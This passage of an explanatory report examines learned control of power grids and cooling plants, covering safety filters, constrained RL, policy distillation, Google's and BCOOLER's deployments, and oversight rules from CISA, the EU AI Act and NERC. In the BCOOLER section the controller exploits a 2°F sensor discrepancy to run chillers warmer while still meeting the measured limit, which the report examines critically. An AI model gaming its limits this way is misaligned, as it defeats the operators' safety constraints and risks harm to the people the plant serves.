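The difference is very large, but there are two reasons to be cautious about it. The agent's score rises slightly as the initial damage gets worse, although a grid that has lost five of its 20 lines should be harder to run than one that has lost a single line. The agent was also compared only with doing nothing. A simple rule that reconnects lines as soon as possible might achieve part of the gain, but Peter and Korkali did not test one.

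### Altered measurements

An agent can also fail because a fault or an attack corrupts its measurements. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) cites earlier research in which small changes to the observations misled standard RL agents. The paper uses RL to train an adversary to find the disturbances that harm a grid controller most, then trains the controller against them. This prepares the controller for the kinds of disturbance the adversary finds, which may not include every fault on a real grid.

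Acting only near an overload makes the agent vulnerable to sensors that read too low. If a sensor reads 10% too low, a line with a true loading of 1.05 appears to be at 0.945, and an agent with a threshold of 0.95 does nothing while the line overheats. Testing an action in a simulator doesn't help if the simulation starts from the same false reading.

Zetto and colleagues found that agents learned fastest and most steadily when they received only line loadings, without voltages, demand or generator output. But a control center can use those other measurements to catch a false loading reading, because the power entering a substation has to match the power leaving it. An agent that receives only loadings can't make that comparison, so something outside the agent has to do it.

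### What the simulator leaves out

Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of substations, but the standard test grids have at most 118. Marchesini and colleagues list other differences. The weather and demand data are realistic but synthetic. Real operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar, and they do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a line to trip. They must also prepare for the loss of any component, whereas the opponent tests only the failures it happens to cause.

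Like PowerGridworld, Grid2Op is fundamentally limited because its power flow calculation describes the grid only after it has settled. On a real transmission grid, voltage or frequency can go out of range within seconds of a switching action, before the grid reaches the state the simulator calculated.

Van der Sar and colleagues note that the simulator also controls voltage and balances generation with demand on the agent's behalf. The competitions therefore tested whether agents could prevent overloaded lines, but not whether they could keep voltage and frequency stable.

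### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of April 28, 2025, which cut off power across mainland Spain and Portugal, shows why that difference matters. Zetto and colleagues mention it as an example of the cascading failures that congested and overloaded lines can cause. But in its official factual report of October 2025, an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, described a cascade of excessive voltages instead. The panel did not attribute the blackout to a learned controller.

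In the half hour before the collapse, the Iberian grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators damped them partly by reducing exports and connecting more lines, which also raised the voltage. Shortly after 12:32, generators began to disconnect. The voltage rose further, more generators disconnected, and the frequency fell. The grid then separated from the rest of Europe and collapsed. The final sequence took about half a minute, a tenth of one five-minute Grid2Op step.

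The competition agents' standard rules include reconnecting lines whenever possible, which usually helps in Grid2Op because it gives the power more paths. But a lightly loaded high-voltage line raises the voltage, so reconnecting one can be harmful when the voltage is already too high. An agent trained only to prevent overloads would have had no reason to learn this. It also could not have responded during the collapse, because the grid would have failed before its next decision.

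## Checking each grid action before it is carried out

The best competition agents simulated several actions and chose the most promising one. A safety filter uses the same kind of simulation only to veto bad actions, even those the policy rates highly. The filter is separate from the policy, so engineers can inspect it, test it and keep it when they retrain the policy. But it depends on a model of the grid, a forecast and a list of alternative actions, and it can fail if any of these is inadequate.

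### Propose, simulate, accept or replace

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter of this kind in Grid2Op. The controller has two layers. A policy trained with PPO proposes a change to the grid, and the filter checks it. Each step runs as follows:

1. The policy receives measurements of the grid and assigns a probability to every action on its list.
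2. The controller picks one action as the proposal.
3. The filter simulates the grid one step ahead with that action and predicts the loading of every line.
4. If the highest predicted loading is within the limit, the controller carries out the action unchanged.
5. Otherwise the filter vetoes the proposal and substitutes another action.

Malik describes the last step in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the limit is typically 1.0, and the filter searches a prepared list for the safe action that differs least from the proposal. In the appendix, the limit is 0.98, and the filter always substitutes doing nothing. The main text also lists line reconnections and generator changes as available actions, whereas the appendix lists only doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. These inconsistencies, and a leftover drafting instruction to replace two figures, are reasons to treat the paper's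 results with more caution than usual.

### Survival over 200 steps

The policies trained on the 14-substation grid. Test episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. In ordinary conditions, the filter raised the average survival of a plain PPO policy from 164 steps to 188. Malik then forced a line out of service in each of 20 episodes.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
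|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Plain PPO with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-layer policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the plain policy's survival. But the average peak of 1.14 means that lines went well over their limits while the filter was running, even though Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant", a condition that always holds. Lines can still fail because a filter can only block harmful actions.

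The two-layer policy did much better, but the filter intervened only once in every four episodes, so the policy's training or its short list of actions probably contributed more than the filter did. Running the two-layer policy through the same outages without the filter would have separated these effects, but the paper reports no such test.

There is also no comparison with an agent that does nothing. On the same grid without forced outages, such an agent lasted 847 steps on average in tests by Zetto and colleagues and 1,584 in tests by Dmitruka and Freivalds, so it would often complete a 200-step episode. The plain PPO policy averaged 164 steps in ordinary conditions, so its actions were probably making the grid worse. A filter that replaced some of them with no action would have helped for that reason alone.

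Malik also ran the policies on a larger grid without retraining them. Malik reports that this grid has 118 buses, but its 59 lines and 37 loads match a 36-substation grid that Marchesini and colleagues list.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Filter without the two-layer policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-layer policy without filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
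| Two-layer policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Every version survived every episode, so these figures don't support Malik's conclusion that the two-layer policy and the filter are both essential. The filter lowered the two-layer policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but plain PPO peaked at 0.88 without a filter. Malik also doesn't explain how a network built for 20 lines could take measurements from 59.

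### A limit on the average

Constrained RL puts the limit into training instead. The policy has to solve

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is a cost that counts violations, and d is the violation budget for an episode. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out that this gives up a strict guarantee in exchange for one about long-term or average performance.

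Suppose the budget is an average of one violation per episode. One policy briefly overloads a single line in every episode. Another has no violations in 99 episodes and 100 in the next, when a cascade blacks out the grid. Both average one violation per episode, so both satisfy the constraint. The bound limits only the average, and the 99 episodes without violations don't reduce the harm to customers in the blackout.

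A budget of zero is much stricter because costs can't be negative, so the average can be zero only if violations essentially never happen. Marchesini and colleagues set a zero budget for failing to meet demand or splitting the grid into separate parts, and a separate budget for overloaded lines. Getting a policy to meet the budget is difficult, and theirs often failed to do so.

A policy that meets its budget in training may not meet it in conditions it wasn't trained on. A filter checks each proposed action against a model of the grid's current state, so it can still work in conditions that are new to the policy, provided the model is accurate there. The two methods can be combined, and the filter should then need to veto fewer actions because the policy has learned to avoid violations.

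### When demand is 5% above the forecast

Suppose the filter predicts that an action will bring the most heavily loaded line to 0.97. Both of the limits that Malik gives, 0.98 and 1.0, allow it. If demand then turns out 5% higher than forecast, and loading rises in proportion, the real figure is

0.97 × 1.05 = 1.02

The line is overloaded even though the filter worked as designed. To tolerate a forecast error of a fraction e, the limit must be at most 1 / (1 + e). For a 5% error, the highest safe limit is 0.952. A limit of 0.98 covers an error of only 2%.

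With this safety margin, the filter would leave almost 5 MW unused on a line rated at 100 MW, even when the forecast was right. It would also reject more actions, and on a busy day it might reject all of them.

Line loading rarely rises in proportion to demand, because extra demand in one town affects some lines far more than others. A better test is to run the power flow again under harder conditions. Grid2Op's *Simulator*, a page of the software's documentation, includes an example with all demand and generation raised by 5%. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes a method that raises demand in stages up to 10% and chooses the action that withstands the largest increase. It also warns that simulations based on poor forecasts give little useful information.

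The documentation also shows how to check the N-1 standard by disconnecting each line in turn after the proposed action. Without this check, a filter would accept a grid like the one in the cascade example, where every line is within its limit but the loss of one path overloads the other. Checking a single proposal on the 36-substation grid takes 60 power flows, one for the intact grid and one for the loss of each line. Checking all 66,978 possible actions this way would take about four million, so checking one proposal takes much less computation than searching for the best action.

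Forecasts are only one source of error. Malik's tests used the same software to simulate the grid and to make the filter's predictions, so they couldn't show what happens when the filter's model is wrong. On a real grid, the model might contain an outdated line rating or the wrong position for a switch. Malik acknowledges that real use would require a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator, or cautious approximations. A filter that checks only line loadings would also miss excessive voltages like those in the Iberian blackout.

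### When every action fails the check

Suppose a line has just failed and these are the only options:

| Option | Highest predicted loading |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.08 |
| Rearrange substation 4 | 1.03 |
| Rearrange substation 7 | 1.05 |

With a limit of 1.0, a filter that replaces every rejected action with doing nothing will reject both helpful actions and leave the grid in the worst of the three states. Five minutes later the measurements will look much the same, so the policy may well propose the same action, and the filter will reject it again. This could explain how the plain policy's loading reached 1.14 with the filter running, but the paper has no step-by-step record to confirm it.

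The filter needs a second rule for these situations, such as choosing the action with the smallest overload. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends an earlier filter so that it can recover after an unexpected disturbance has already broken a limit. A common way to do this is to relax the limit by an amount ε and charge for it. For a line's loading ρ, the rule becomes

ρ ≤ 1 + ε, with a penalty of λ₁ε + λ₂ε²

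Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, where any local optimum is also the best solution overall, a large enough λ₁ ensures that the best solution breaks the limit only when no solution can meet it. A penalty in an RL reward does not guarantee this, whereas the filter solves the problem again for the grid's current state. Choosing among switching actions is not a convex problem, but a filter with a short list of actions can rank them.

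Ranking actions helps only if the list includes a useful one. Zetto and colleagues compared action lists of different lengths on the 14-substation grid, and the shortest, with 82 actions, did worse than one with 203. They suggest that heavy pruning removes unusual grid arrangements that are needed in extreme congestion. Keeping only actions that look conservative may therefore remove the one needed to keep the grid running.

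If no switching action is enough, the fallback has to be more expensive, such as paying generators to change their output or disconnecting some customers. Doing nothing can be unsafe on a grid, just as switching off the coils would not save an unstable plasma in a tokamak.

### Safe now, trapped later

An action can pass the check and still leave the grid with no good option at the next step. One reason is the waiting time after each change, which Grid2Op's *Observation* lists separately for every line and substation. Suppose that at noon a line's loading is 0.99 and the policy proposes rearranging substation 5 to reduce it to 0.95. The action passes the check and is carried out. At 12:05 demand jumps, and only another change at substation 5 could prevent an overload, but the waiting time rules it out. If the controller had left the loading at 0.99 at noon, it could have rearranged substation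 5 at 12:05.

Malik's results may include a milder version of this trap. Runs that combined random actions with the filter lasted only 102 steps in ordinary conditions, although the average peak loading was 0.96. If the only actions were disconnections, as the appendix says, each one could pass the check but leave fewer paths for the power, until the grid failed.

The general remedy is to keep the grid inside an invariant set, a group of safe states in which each state has some permitted action that leads to another state in the group. Schoellig and colleagues review several ways to do this. Computing the largest such set in advance is impractical for a grid because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With only ten possible values for each of its 20 line loadings, the smallest test grid would have 10²⁰ combinations.

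A control barrier function is much cheaper. It measures the remaining margin b, which on a grid could be 1 minus the highest loading, and limits how quickly an action may use it up:

next margin ≥ present margin − α(present margin)

If α takes half of the margin, a grid at 0.90 may go no higher than 0.95 in the next step, and then no higher than 0.975. The loading approaches the limit more slowly, which leaves more time to find a way to avoid it. When Malik combined the two-layer policy with a filter like this, the peak loading was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary filter. But the method guarantees safety only if some action can always satisfy the rule. A line failure that raises the loading from 0.90 to 1.40 in one step breaks the rule whatever the controller does.

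A predictive safety filter checks further ahead. It accepts a proposal only if it can find a backup plan that stays within the limits for several steps and ends in a state where a trusted controller can take over. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), if the filter can't find a new full-length plan, it follows the rest of the last one, then hands over to the trusted controller. The plant therefore always has a course of action when the filter rejects a proposal.

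Longer plans take more computing, and simulating every possible sequence of actions is impractical even on the smallest grid. Model predictive shielding needs less computing because it simulates only one fixed backup controller. Looking an hour ahead then takes about 12 power flows, but the filter will reject some actions that a different backup could have made safe. The tree search that Zetto and colleagues tested falls between the two, running up to 250 simulations per decision. It survived 98% of the episode but needed about 40 million training steps, while an enhanced PPO agent survived 92% with about 100,000.

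Forecasts also get less accurate further into the future, so a longer plan needs wider margins towards its end. The simulator has to include the right rules too. Grid2Op's *Simulator* does not model waiting times, automatic disconnection of overloaded lines or battery drain, so a plan made with it could rely on the second change at substation 5 that the real rules forbid.

The trusted controller at the end of the plan is the hardest part to provide. Demand on a grid changes constantly, so an arrangement that is safe at midnight may be overloaded by evening. Someone has to design a fallback controller that works across those conditions, test it and keep it ready. Using it may mean paying for generator changes or cutting off customers.

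### Turning the policy into readable rules

A filter checks one action at a time and doesn't show engineers how the policy tends to behave. Dmitruka and Freivalds approached this problem through distillation, training a simpler model to imitate a complex one. They ran their PPO network on the 14-substation grid and recorded its choices whenever a line's loading passed 0.85. They then fitted a decision tree with at most 100 end points to these choices. The tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

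The tree's choice matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. Much of the policy was simple. The first question is which busbar a particular piece of equipment is connected to. A single end point of the tree covers 89.6% of the examples, and the recommended change at substation 8 is the same for all of them.

Distillation did not reduce performance in this test, since the tree outlasted the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds think one reason is that the network was only partly trained and still chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree always gives the same answer to the same measurements. Some of the gain may have come from removing that randomness, and testing the network with its first choice every time would show how much. A better-trained network might lose some performance when reduced to a tree with 100 end points.

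The tree is a poor guide to how the network works. When the researchers measured which inputs mattered most, they found that the network relied mainly on line loadings, while the tree relied mainly on how equipment was connected. Checking the tree therefore doesn't check the network, and the operator would need to run the tree itself to benefit from the audit. The researchers also warn that the tree's rules may work poorly when the grid is in a familiar arrangement but under unfamiliar electrical conditions.

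The paper reports no test of whether grid operators can read the tree. The tree can ask up to 18 questions before it reaches an action, and a person may not be able to follow them in the few minutes available to approve a proposal. A test could plant errors in several trees and measure how many of the errors operators catch, and how quickly.

Dmitruka and Freivalds don't consider the tree safe enough to run alone. They recommend adding action filters, checks for the loss of a line, detection of unfamiliar conditions and a conservative fallback. In the episode where the tree pushed a line's loading above 1.2, reading the tree's rules beforehand might not have revealed the danger, because the loading also depended on demand at that moment. Simulating the action just before it was carried out would have been more likely to reveal it.

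## Learned control on live systems and the rules for it

The safety filter that Malik tested and the decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds built ran on simulated grids. By 2018, a learned controller was running several real cooling plants, which chill the water that carries heat out of large buildings and data centers. Mistakes there are easier to recover from than on a power grid, because water warms slowly and a poor setting usually wastes electricity before it damages anything.

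### From advice to control in Google's data centers

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers, and the operators applied them by hand. Its successor applied the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that operators' feedback led to the change. The operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to stop approving each action, a step that many safety rules rely on.

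Every five minutes, the newer program collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use. Among the combinations that met a list of safety limits, it chose the one with the lowest predicted use. Google calls this direct control, but the data center's own control system still checked each command against a second list of limits before carrying it out.

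Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including this double check. The program discarded any action whose effects it could not predict confidently. If the program broke a safety limit, the plant switched automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators could switch the plant from the program to conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the program within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings.

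The reported savings in energy per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They were measured against the same data centers' past performance, so any other improvement made during those months would also have counted.

It is debatable whether the data-center system was RL. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed RL without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. A later paper from DeepMind and Google describes its own RL algorithm as similar to the one in the data centers, which is some evidence that the system was RL. The label makes little difference for safety, because a neural network's prediction errors can lead to bad commands in either case.

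### Learning from the building itself

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), reports a better-designed test. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, to run a controller called BCOOLER at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Most earlier reinforcement learning controllers for buildings had run only in simulation, and the exceptions the paper lists controlled only a single room, one floor of an office, and the water heating of 20 houses.

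BCOOLER set targets for existing controllers to follow, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, and chose how many pumps and cooling towers to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Every five minutes it worked as follows:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 limits on its commands.
2. Ten neural networks predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes, both to energy use and to 24 measured quantities that had limits of their own.
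3. It discarded every combination that might break one of those 24 limits.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest energy use. In 5% of cases it tried a promising one whose effects were less certain, in order to learn.

The third step allows for uncertainty through the disagreement among the ten networks. A combination passes only if

μ + σ ≤ limit

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2°F. If σ is 0.5, the total is 44.7 and the combination passes. If σ is 1.0, the total is 45.2 and BCOOLER rejects it. The tearing controller on DIII-D had no such deduction for uncertainty. The method still fails if all ten networks make the same mistake, which is possible because they learn from the same data.

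The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER learned from the real plants and retrained every day. Learning was slow because a day of operation yields only about 300 examples. The archive of past operation was more than ten times larger but much less useful, because Trane's conventional controller had followed fixed rules and many settings hardly varied. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand without using the settings, so they were useless for choosing settings even though their average error was low.

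Luo and colleagues found the problem with tests based on engineering knowledge. They changed one setting in a recorded situation, such as the chiller temperature by half a degree, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They then chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control. A grid operator with decades of records could have the same problem, because a predictor can score well on those records without learning what any action does.

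The designers also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not start or stop more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### Savings and broken limits

BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. Trane had tuned its conventional controller before the test, so the comparison was demanding.

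The savings were smallest when the weather was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was running near full capacity and the controller had few choices left to improve. Air conditioning also strains a power grid most during those hours, so the average savings probably overstate how much a controller like this would help the grid then.

BCOOLER kept the 24 measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some of the breaches were unavoidable because certain combinations of limits left no permitted setting. The building managers had never had to write their limits as inequalities before, and the team had to find the conflicting limits and relax them one by one.

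In one case BCOOLER learned to exploit a faulty sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where the 45°F limit applied, so BCOOLER could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as a strength, which it is if the main pipe's sensor is right. If that sensor is the faulty one, the water is at 47°F. And if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would deliver water 2°F too warm until the networks adjusted.

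### Handing control back

The conventional controller ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER's settings had no effect until an operator turned a switch. The conventional controller took over again automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted settings. Either the developers or Trane could also end BCOOLER's control whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

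This arrangement supplies the automatic trigger that the EXL-50U tokamak lacked. It works partly because a cooling plant leaves minutes to react, and partly because the fallback already suited the same building in the same conditions. The alternating days also had an unplanned benefit, because running the fallback every other day showed that it still worked.

The evidence about later use is less clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the work with Trane as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), Google installed an RL controller across its data centers worldwide from 2016 and cut cooling energy by 40%. But Google says that the 2016 version only gave advice, and that in 2018 direct control was running in "multiple" data centers with savings of about 30%.

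### What grid control rooms use

Operational technology is the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint document by nine security agencies from seven countries, sorts established and potential uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. Some local controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a device in a known safe state. Further from the equipment, models provide fault warnings, predict when machines will need maintenance, and generate recommendations for operators. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. None of the document's examples is an RL policy that switches power lines.

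*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers both current and possible future uses of machine learning in operations and planning. A technique's inclusion in the paper therefore does not prove that the control room depends on it.

Some control rooms now use language models to search for information. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account that also draws on California's grid operator, gives the example of an operator who asks which outages affect "COI". A general chatbot might interpret this as a certificate of insurance, while a specialized one would interpret it as the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link. The operator still decides what to do with the answer, so a wrong answer can do harm only if the operator believes it. That is a real risk when the operator is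 in a hurry.

| System | Method | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data center cooling | Neural-network prediction, possibly RL | Commands equipment, after a local check | In operation at several sites by 2018 |
| BCOOLER | RL | Sets targets and turns equipment on or off | Two trials of three months each |
| Small models in local controllers | Other machine learning | Detects faults, sometimes helps with control | In some modern devices |
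| ERCOT's applications | Other machine learning | Supports operations and planning | Current and possible uses |
| OATI's outage questions | Language model | Advises | Vendor's account of field experience |

The two grid examples that name an operator show that "AI in the control room" can mean a forecast or a search tool, which has very different risks from a policy that commands equipment. Both examples are North American, so they can't show what operators in Europe or China do.

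### The joint guidance

The CISA document, published in December 2025, is voluntary. The agencies first ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job. If an owner still chooses AI, they recommend testing it first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then on the live plant.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They are stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". When AI changes the control logic, they recommend including points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors.

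This advice suits a grid controller that acts every five minutes far better than a tokamak controller that acts 10,000 times a second. Even with five minutes between actions, Google's experience suggests that operators will tire of approving every one. Their job would be more manageable if the controller acted only near an overload, because most steps would then need no approval.

For manual operation, the agencies want any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or on people, at performance thresholds that the owner sets in advance. They also want staff to keep the skills to run the plant by hand, and to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or the sound and feel of a machine. Incident plans should cover failures of the AI as well as attacks on it. (Attackers' own use of AI to break into utilities, the subject of OT Cyber Coalition's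 *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, is a separate risk.)

The agencies also ask owners to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a fault develops in one hour out of every 1,000, and a model detects 90% of faults but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal hours. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.08

Eleven out of twelve alarms would be false, even though the model seems accurate. Operators who learn to dismiss false alarms may also dismiss the real one.

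The agencies recommend testing a model in stages before it reaches the live plant and also updating it continuously with new data, but it is hard to do both. BCOOLER changed every day, which leaves no time for a long series of tests on each version. Luo and colleagues relied mainly on their engineering tests to decide whether to deploy a new model, and an automatic test of that kind is probably the only practical check on a model that changes so often.

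### The European start date

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI systems meant as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed them until December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2, 2028. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight have not changed.

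Lewis Silkin, a law firm, points out that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. A network that decides when to disconnect an overheating line would very likely qualify as a safety component, since its failure could endanger people or property. A program that only lowers a building's cooling bill probably would not. An agent that reroutes power is harder to classify, because it is meant to relieve congestion cheaply but its mistakes could black out a city.

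The table compares the joint guidance with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| | Joint guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, now from December 2027 |
| Testing | Test equipment first, then realistic systems, then the live plant | Before sale or first use, against measures set in advance |
| Human authority | A person takes part in critical decisions | People must be able to override or stop the system |
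| Manual operation | Return to conventional or manual control, and staff who keep their skills | Backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust |
| Incidents | Response plans and voluntary sharing of information | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities |

The Act gives providers at most two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends after a few hours is serious but arguably not irreversible, so this deadline may not apply to many failures a grid controller could cause. If a failure hurts people or seriously damages property, the provider has to report it on that ground instead.

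The Act requires less manual skill than the guidance calls for. A utility could meet the Act's requirement for a stop button even if its staff had forgotten how to run the grid manually after pressing it.

### Standards written for people and fixed software

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* reports that NERC told the US Department of Energy that AI can support the grid's operation, planning and security, and that NERC will monitor the risks. Schlottmann adds that AI does not change a utility's basic obligations. These include employing certified system operators and reporting major disturbances.

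Those obligations are hard to apply to software that changes. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, another vendor's page, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not anticipate self-learning or frequently updated systems. It leaves open who approves a model, how utilities check its accuracy against the physics of the grid, and how they keep track of updates.

Some people in the industry have suggested rewriting the personnel standard so that an AI agent could count as a vetted and trained employee, with full electronic access to grid systems. A critic of the idea argues in an Energy Central opinion piece that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, because nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. The argument is persuasive for language models but weaker for a decision tree with 100 end points,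 which engineers can read in full, or for the EXL-50U policy, whose whole behavior can be plotted as one curve. A rule against all AI control would ban these simpler systems too.

### Data centers that leave the grid together

NERC's most concrete recent work on AI concerns data centers' electricity use. In 2026, demand from data centers served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, fell by 3 gigawatts within seconds. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) connects the event to an earlier one that NERC investigated in 2024.

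Data centers protect their computers by switching to backup power when the grid voltage dips. One site doing this causes little trouble, but if dozens respond to the same dip, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand, and voltage and frequency rise. Although each site's protection works as designed, together they can turn a brief dip into a larger disturbance in the opposite direction. The Iberian blackout showed how dangerous rising voltage can be.

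The proposed remedy is a "ride-through" rule, which would require large sites to stay connected during short disturbances. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that NERC's proposed standards would cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts. Sixty sites of the minimum size would total 3 gigawatts. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November. These proposals govern how data centers behave as customers and would not regulate a learned controller in a control room.

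### The Carnegie argument

On December 3, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that adoption in the United States is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect the stakes to be higher this time, because an AI error at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while one in a utility's control system could cut off power or water.

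The comparison is a good reason to act early, because safeguards are harder to add once a system is in place. It is weaker evidence about the present. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, but the uses that CISA and OATI describe are mainly prediction and advice. If those tools failed, operators would lose forecasts and warnings, which is serious, but conventional controls would keep working.

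Part of the concern is that a few companies supply the technology. Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 about a similar concentration in cloud computing, and they regard several large cloud outages since then as confirmation. Concentration matters even if the shared product is no less reliable than its rivals. Suppose ten utilities each use a controller with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, an average of one failure every ten days across the group. If the controllers fail independently, the chance that five or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten run the same model and fail because of a shared fault, they all fail together on one day in 100.

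The N-1 standard covers only the loss of one component, but a faulty update to a shared model could affect every control room at once. In practice, the effect would fall between these extremes, because utilities have different equipment and could install updates on different days.

Variety also has a drawback, because agents trained separately can work badly together, as in the PNNL test. If neighboring utilities bought controllers from rival suppliers, the controllers would be less likely to share a fault but more likely to interfere with one another. Testing them together in a simulator would reduce the interference while keeping the protection against shared faults.

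AI also depends on power, water and telecommunications, and the companies that provide these increasingly use AI. If a grid operator's forecasting software runs in a distant data center, a blackout that cuts the connection would leave the operator without forecasts while it is trying to restore power. Backup generators keep the computers running for a time, but they don't repair the connection. The joint guidance suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on site without a constant internet connection. Running the forecasting software this way would let the operator keep using it when the connection fails.

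### Fewer people who can step in

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace human labor gradually, which would give people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. The joint guidance describes the same process in a control room, where staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

Operators can quickly lose practice when a controller takes over most of their decisions. Suppose ten operators share 20 difficult switching decisions a month, or two each. If a controller takes over 95% of them, one is left each month, and each operator makes one every ten months. That decision is also likely to be harder than average, because the controller handles the more routine ones. The controller's own record would not show that the operators had lost practice.

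Google's override and BCOOLER's switch both return control to conventional automation, so neither solves this problem. Conventional automation is enough for a cooling plant, where written rules can run the equipment unaided. No such set of rules covers every situation on a transmission grid, so its fallback includes people. A grid operator could use a schedule like BCOOLER's and turn the learned controller off on some days. This would give up part of the savings, but it would keep the staff in practice and show whether they can still run the grid without it.

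Pendleton and colleagues urge federal and state governments, businesses and other organizations to carry out their recommendations before AI becomes too costly to remove or repair. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes officially designating the AI industry as part of the country's critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The article mentions that the choice of a lead agency could be contentious. The designation would help to secure AI suppliers, but the controllers they sell could still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

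### The case for adoption and against heavy rules

Delaying learned control also means forgoing energy savings. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate that space cooling uses about 10% of the world's electricity, so a 10% saving in every cooling system would reduce total demand by 1%. The actual reduction would be much smaller, because the tests covered two large central plants and most of the world's air conditioners are small. Even a fraction of that saving would be worthwhile, and the risk is modest in a building with a working fallback.

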